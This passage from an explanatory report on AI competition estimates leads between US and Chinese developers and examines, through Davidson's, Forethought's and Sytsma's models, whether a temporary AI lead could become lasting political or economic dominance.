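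These results help estimate how far apart the companies might be when an explosion starts. If the leader were a week ahead and moving at nine times the old pace, the gap would be about two months of progress at the old pace. But companies with similar models may not automate their research in the same week. Present leads also don't show how fast rivals could copy the leader after that, because people still do much of the research today and companies sell access to most of their best systems.

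Estimates for Chinese and open-weight models vary more. Open-weight models lag by four months on average, and by more in cyber capabilities. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index in October and the best closed models scored 171. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% for October. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how quickly the underlying scores rise.

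By late November the outlook for Chinese developers was worse. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) says they may fall up to nine months behind and blames chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Chips as a brake on followers

Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US and about 10% to China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, Colossus 2, has about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese site to stay far behind it until at least 2028. Export controls also limit what China can make domestically.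 In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

Chinese companies have partly made up for this shortage by renting chips abroad. Remote access gives them the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and was on course to give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. By comparison, all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026, the main type at the Chinese site, equal about 690,000 H100s on Cottier and Bye's figures.

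A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 threatens this supply. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American AI companies are also cracking down on distillation, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* says the two measures together threaten methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. The measures are already delaying a flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot, which makes Kimi, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas, according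 to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

In a software intelligence explosion, a party with fewer chips would run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments. Under Davidson and Houlden's growth equation, if labour and experiments matter equally, a party with a seventh of the leader's chips would improve its software about a third as fast from the same starting point. This roughly threefold difference is close to the fourfold difference in the copying model. The national figures may exaggerate the difference between individual projects, since several American companies share the US total and China could pool its chips.

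The copying model also suggests that the crackdown on distillation could matter more than the chip rule. When c is 1, halving the pace of the follower's own research widens the long-run gap from 3 years to 3.5, while halving c widens it to 6. In practice the two measures overlap, because a follower needs chips to train on a rival's answers or to run a stolen model.

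## Could a temporary lead become lasting political or economic dominance?

Rivals may close a capability gap soon after the leader slows down, but the effects of what the leader did in the meantime could last much longer. A few people could use the gap to take political power, or a country could use it to grow until it produced most of the world's output.

### Exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's coup report that a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy if nobody else could use AI that surpassed top human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion and hacking. If everyone had such AI, different groups could keep each other in check.

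The relevant gap is between a project's leaders and everyone else, including their own staff, and it can be large even when rival companies are close. Forethought expects it to widen as companies delay releases and AI systems replace the researchers who now use the newest models. Chief executives or heads of state could then demand personal, unrestricted use of those models. They could also hide how capable the models were, since no rule required companies to disclose this for internal models when Forethought's report came out in April 2025.

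The argument requires AI far beyond that of 2025, weak oversight and somebody willing to try to seize power. Davidson and his co-authors make no claim about how common such people are. They consider the risk much higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several. A successful group might not need its lead for long, because it could use loyal AI systems to replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers have always needed.

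Their main remedy for exclusive access is to share it, more widely for some capabilities than for others. They would make strategic advice widely available and give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems. Employees and outside auditors would get access to the AI that does AI research, and several government bodies would oversee military AI. However, each extra user creates another opportunity for theft or misuse. They also advise against merging a country's AI projects unless other risks make it necessary.

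### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. He assumes that AI and robots can do all human work, both physical and mental. A country could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect this.

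Davidson models the acceleration with a hyperbolic equation, in which the larger economy also grows faster:

output at time t = starting output / (1 − k × starting output × t)

Suppose one party starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, and they neither trade nor copy each other. The table shows how the split changes as the larger party approaches the date when the equation gives it infinite output.

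| Share of the time to that date | 0% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger party's share of output | 60% | 67% | 86% | 98% |

Most of the change comes near the end, when growth is extremely fast. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years before one country could produce almost everything. This follows from the same arithmetic that turns a lead of months in AI into a gap of years. At today's 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leading economy 128 times as large as the other.

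### Trade, interdependence and copying

Countries that trade with each other grow like a single large economy. If the US, with about 25% of world output, stopped trading with the rest of the world, the other 75% could outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks AI could take the US past half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold around the industrial revolution, and a similar rise in US output relative to everyone else's would give the US about 70%. The precedent is weak, because Britain went from about 1% to 8%, still far below half. A bloc is a more realistic candidate than the US alone. On Davidson's figures, the US, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over half of world output, though losing any one member would take the bloc below half.

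No country can make everything it needs. The supply chain for chips runs through many countries, and without trade the US would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson answers that a leader could accept a temporary loss. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, their shares of total output would stay the same and the larger party would still win. The leader could also threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

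This reply depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If the larger party in the 60/40 example lost two thirds of its output and the smaller one lost half, they would have equal output. Even with equal proportional losses, cutting output to a third would triple the time until output becomes infinite in Davidson's equation. The setback is brief only if growth is already very fast.

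Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can buy a robot and take it apart. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad, because AI labour is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to build robots with German machines. Those robots, and the robots they go on to build, are then in Germany.

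To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. Davidson sees two ways that could happen. A group that had seized power might block them deliberately, so political dominance could lead to economic dominance. Or the US and its allies might block them to outgrow authoritarian states, extending today's chip controls. Anthropic has already argued that action by the US and its allies could "lock in" a 12-to-24-month lead in AI.

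A bloc might also hesitate to set a precedent, because if 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from splitting off. He is unsure whether copying would keep the leading country or bloc below 90% of world output.

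### Could one company do it?

A company could more easily refuse trades that helped its rivals, but it would start with far less capital. Davidson imagines a company that briefly has a monopoly on the best AI and uses it to build physical capital such as factories and robots. He generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and that it has nine months before a rival catches up in AI.

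| Time for the company's capital to double | 1 month | 3 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital after nine months | $512 trillion | $8 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Time to reach $400 trillion | 9 months | 26 months | 9 years |

Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AI matches human workers was a doubling time of about a year, which would be too slow for the company to make meaningful progress. He later decided that the calculation should start at the end of the software explosion, when the company's AI would be far better at designing robots. That makes the scenario more plausible, though he still considers it unlikely. The calculation also keeps everyone else's capital fixed at $400 trillion.

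### Would followers have time to catch up?

Kokotajlo took a stronger position in an online exchange with Davidson. He thought that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the world with a six-month lead if progress were as fast as in *AI 2027* and nobody attacked or blockaded it. As he had in 2019, he expected copying to stay at human speed, so a new product would be obsolete before others could reproduce it.

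Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, so copying would also speed up. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind would be far too weak for that. Davidson largely accepted this for an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*. He estimated that a six-month lead would then mean about a million times more effective compute, perhaps equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast.

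Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed more about what happens afterwards. Davidson pointed out that followers would get AI about as good as the leader's once software progress reached its limit, and could still compete if building robots and factories took many more years. Kokotajlo expected software progress and this building to overlap. He thought the leader might own more than half of the capital that mattered for further growth by the time followers had equally good AI.

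Whether a temporary lead lasts depends on how quickly factories and robots can build more of themselves. Davidson thought it was hard to know whether capital would double in less than three months so soon after the software explosion. He also noted that a company such as ASML, with a near-monopoly on something the leader needed, could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with the follower. Kokotajlo thought superintelligent AI would find ways around such a company. But he withdrew one version of his example of an Israeli lead, in which the US had more than ten times as many chips, because he expected the US to catch up quickly.

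### Making a lead permanent

Even a country with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop pulling away. The others would then catch up, just as a follower in AI catches up with a leader that can't improve any further. Davidson argues that resources in space could prevent this. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever claimed the rest would have far more energy than the Earth receives.

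If countries claimed space resources in proportion to their output, a country with 90% of world output would get 90% of the resources and keep them after every country had the same technology. A country with 60% could gain more than its share only if arriving first let it exclude others, and Davidson leaves open whether it could do so. His argument also depends on the leader reaching space on a large scale before its lead ends.

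### A model of economic divergence

Davidson's equation leaves out copying and hardware shortages, the two things most likely to hold a leader back. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, presents a model that includes both. A decisive economic advantage is a state of competition in which the leader's advantage reinforces itself and the follower cannot restore the balance.

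Sytsma follows three gaps between a leading and a following bloc: in the quality of their AI technology, in how widely they deploy it, and in the hardware they have to run it. Together with ordinary capital, these determine the gap in income. Once the initial head start is over, the gaps change like this:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − penalty for too little hardware

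change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

A negative λ means that the gap tends to close, for instance through copying. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI, as in an intelligence explosion. In this model, the gaps then always grow. The other terms link the gaps to each other. Deployment provides experience that improves the technology (β), better technology encourages deployment (ρ), and higher income pays for hardware (μ).

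These links can make the gaps grow even when λx is negative and technology leaks to the follower. If the leader has all the hardware it needs, this happens when βρ is greater than λx × λz. If a shortage of hardware limits deployment and investment adjusts quickly, it happens when

βμ > λx × (λh + μ)

Sytsma gives example values for several scenarios. Two of them show how the second condition works:

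| | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx and λh | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Learning from deployment (β) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Income spent on hardware (μ) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| βμ | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| λx × (λh + μ) | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Result | Gap shrinks | Gap grows |

Copying closes gaps faster in the flywheel scenario than in the stable one, but the leader still pulls away because it learns so much from deployment and reinvests its income. With these values, the gap eventually doubles about every four and a half years. In the stable scenario the gap shrinks, but it takes about 32 years to halve, so a follower might find it hard to distinguish from a permanent one.

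The stable case also depends on scarce hardware. If the leader had plenty of chips, βρ would be 0.08, which is more than λx × λz at 0.0225, so the gap would grow. A chip shortage can therefore keep a follower from falling further behind by limiting how much AI the leader can use.

### What decides the results

Nobody has measured most of these inputs, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it built up an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware. A head start in this sense differs slightly from a lead. With mid-range values, a six-month head start puts the leader's technology about 28% ahead before any feedback.

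The table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. This requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for 20 years.

| Head start | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment adjusts quickly | 46% | 53% | 57% | 62% |
| Investment adjusts slowly | 39% | 45% | 46% | 58% |

The gaps closed in about a fifth of the runs. A longer head start made divergence more extreme but no more common, because it only sets the initial size of the gaps, while the strength of the feedback terms determines whether they grow. In the remaining runs the gaps grew without reaching 100-fold, and the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. Sytsma counts even these modest outcomes as decisive economic advantages.

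The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, above all the range for λx, from −0.30 to 0.50, so they are not probabilities of real events. Every value in that range was equally likely, so λx was positive in about 62.5% of runs. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware drove the divergence in 80 of the others, and the loop between deployment and learning alone drove it in the remaining two. Roughly 78% of runs with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5% of the rest, so an extreme gap was possible without an intelligence explosion but rare.

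The top of that range is partly a guess. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's work on software progress, then assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying. If half of the speed-up remained, the maximum would be twice as high.

Even Sytsma's fastest rate, 0.5 a year, is slow by Forethought's standards. At that rate, the self-reinforcing term alone doubles the technology gap in about 1.4 years. (Sytsma measures gaps in logarithms, so doubling one turns a 2X advantage into 4X.) In Forethought's 40% case, a gap of four months of progress grows ninefold, to three years, in as little as four months. Ninefold growth at Sytsma's fastest rate would take 4.4 years.

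However, Sytsma's feedback never runs out because he holds λx constant for 20 years, whereas a software explosion would reach a limit. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing forever. A fast explosion that soon ended might work more like a large head start, after which λx turned negative. Whether the leader kept pulling away would then depend on hardware and reinvestment, which is close to what Davidson and Kokotajlo debated.

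### Could a follower stop it?

Sytsma tested two policies for the follower by rerunning the simulations that had reached a 100-fold gap. The follower acted once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its expansion of hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to limit where the leader can sell its AI.

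When λx was negative, the strongest version of denial kept the gap below 100-fold in 93% of cases, and the medium version did so in 68%. When λx was positive, the figures were 12% and 6%. Even the strongest version of containment kept the gap below 100-fold in only 19% of cases when λx was negative and under 1% when it was positive. Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped, but when λx was positive, strong denial still prevented only about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps.

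The size of the policies explains part of this difference. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, which does little when λx can be as high as 0.5. The results therefore do not rule out a larger effect from a policy that slowed the leader's AI research more sharply. However, a follower with a fifth of the leader's income might struggle to impose any of these policies. With today's chip controls, the leading country is restricting its rivals, not the reverse.

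### From economic size to control

A 100-fold income gap would not necessarily let one country control another, and Sytsma does not claim that it would. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised this objection to Davidson, writing that the US economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the US cannot dominate either because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

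Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. He replied that a country so far ahead economically would probably also develop technology that could disarm its rivals, though he called this prediction more speculative. Until it did, the leader could produce nearly all of the world's output and still be unable to force a nuclear-armed state to obey.
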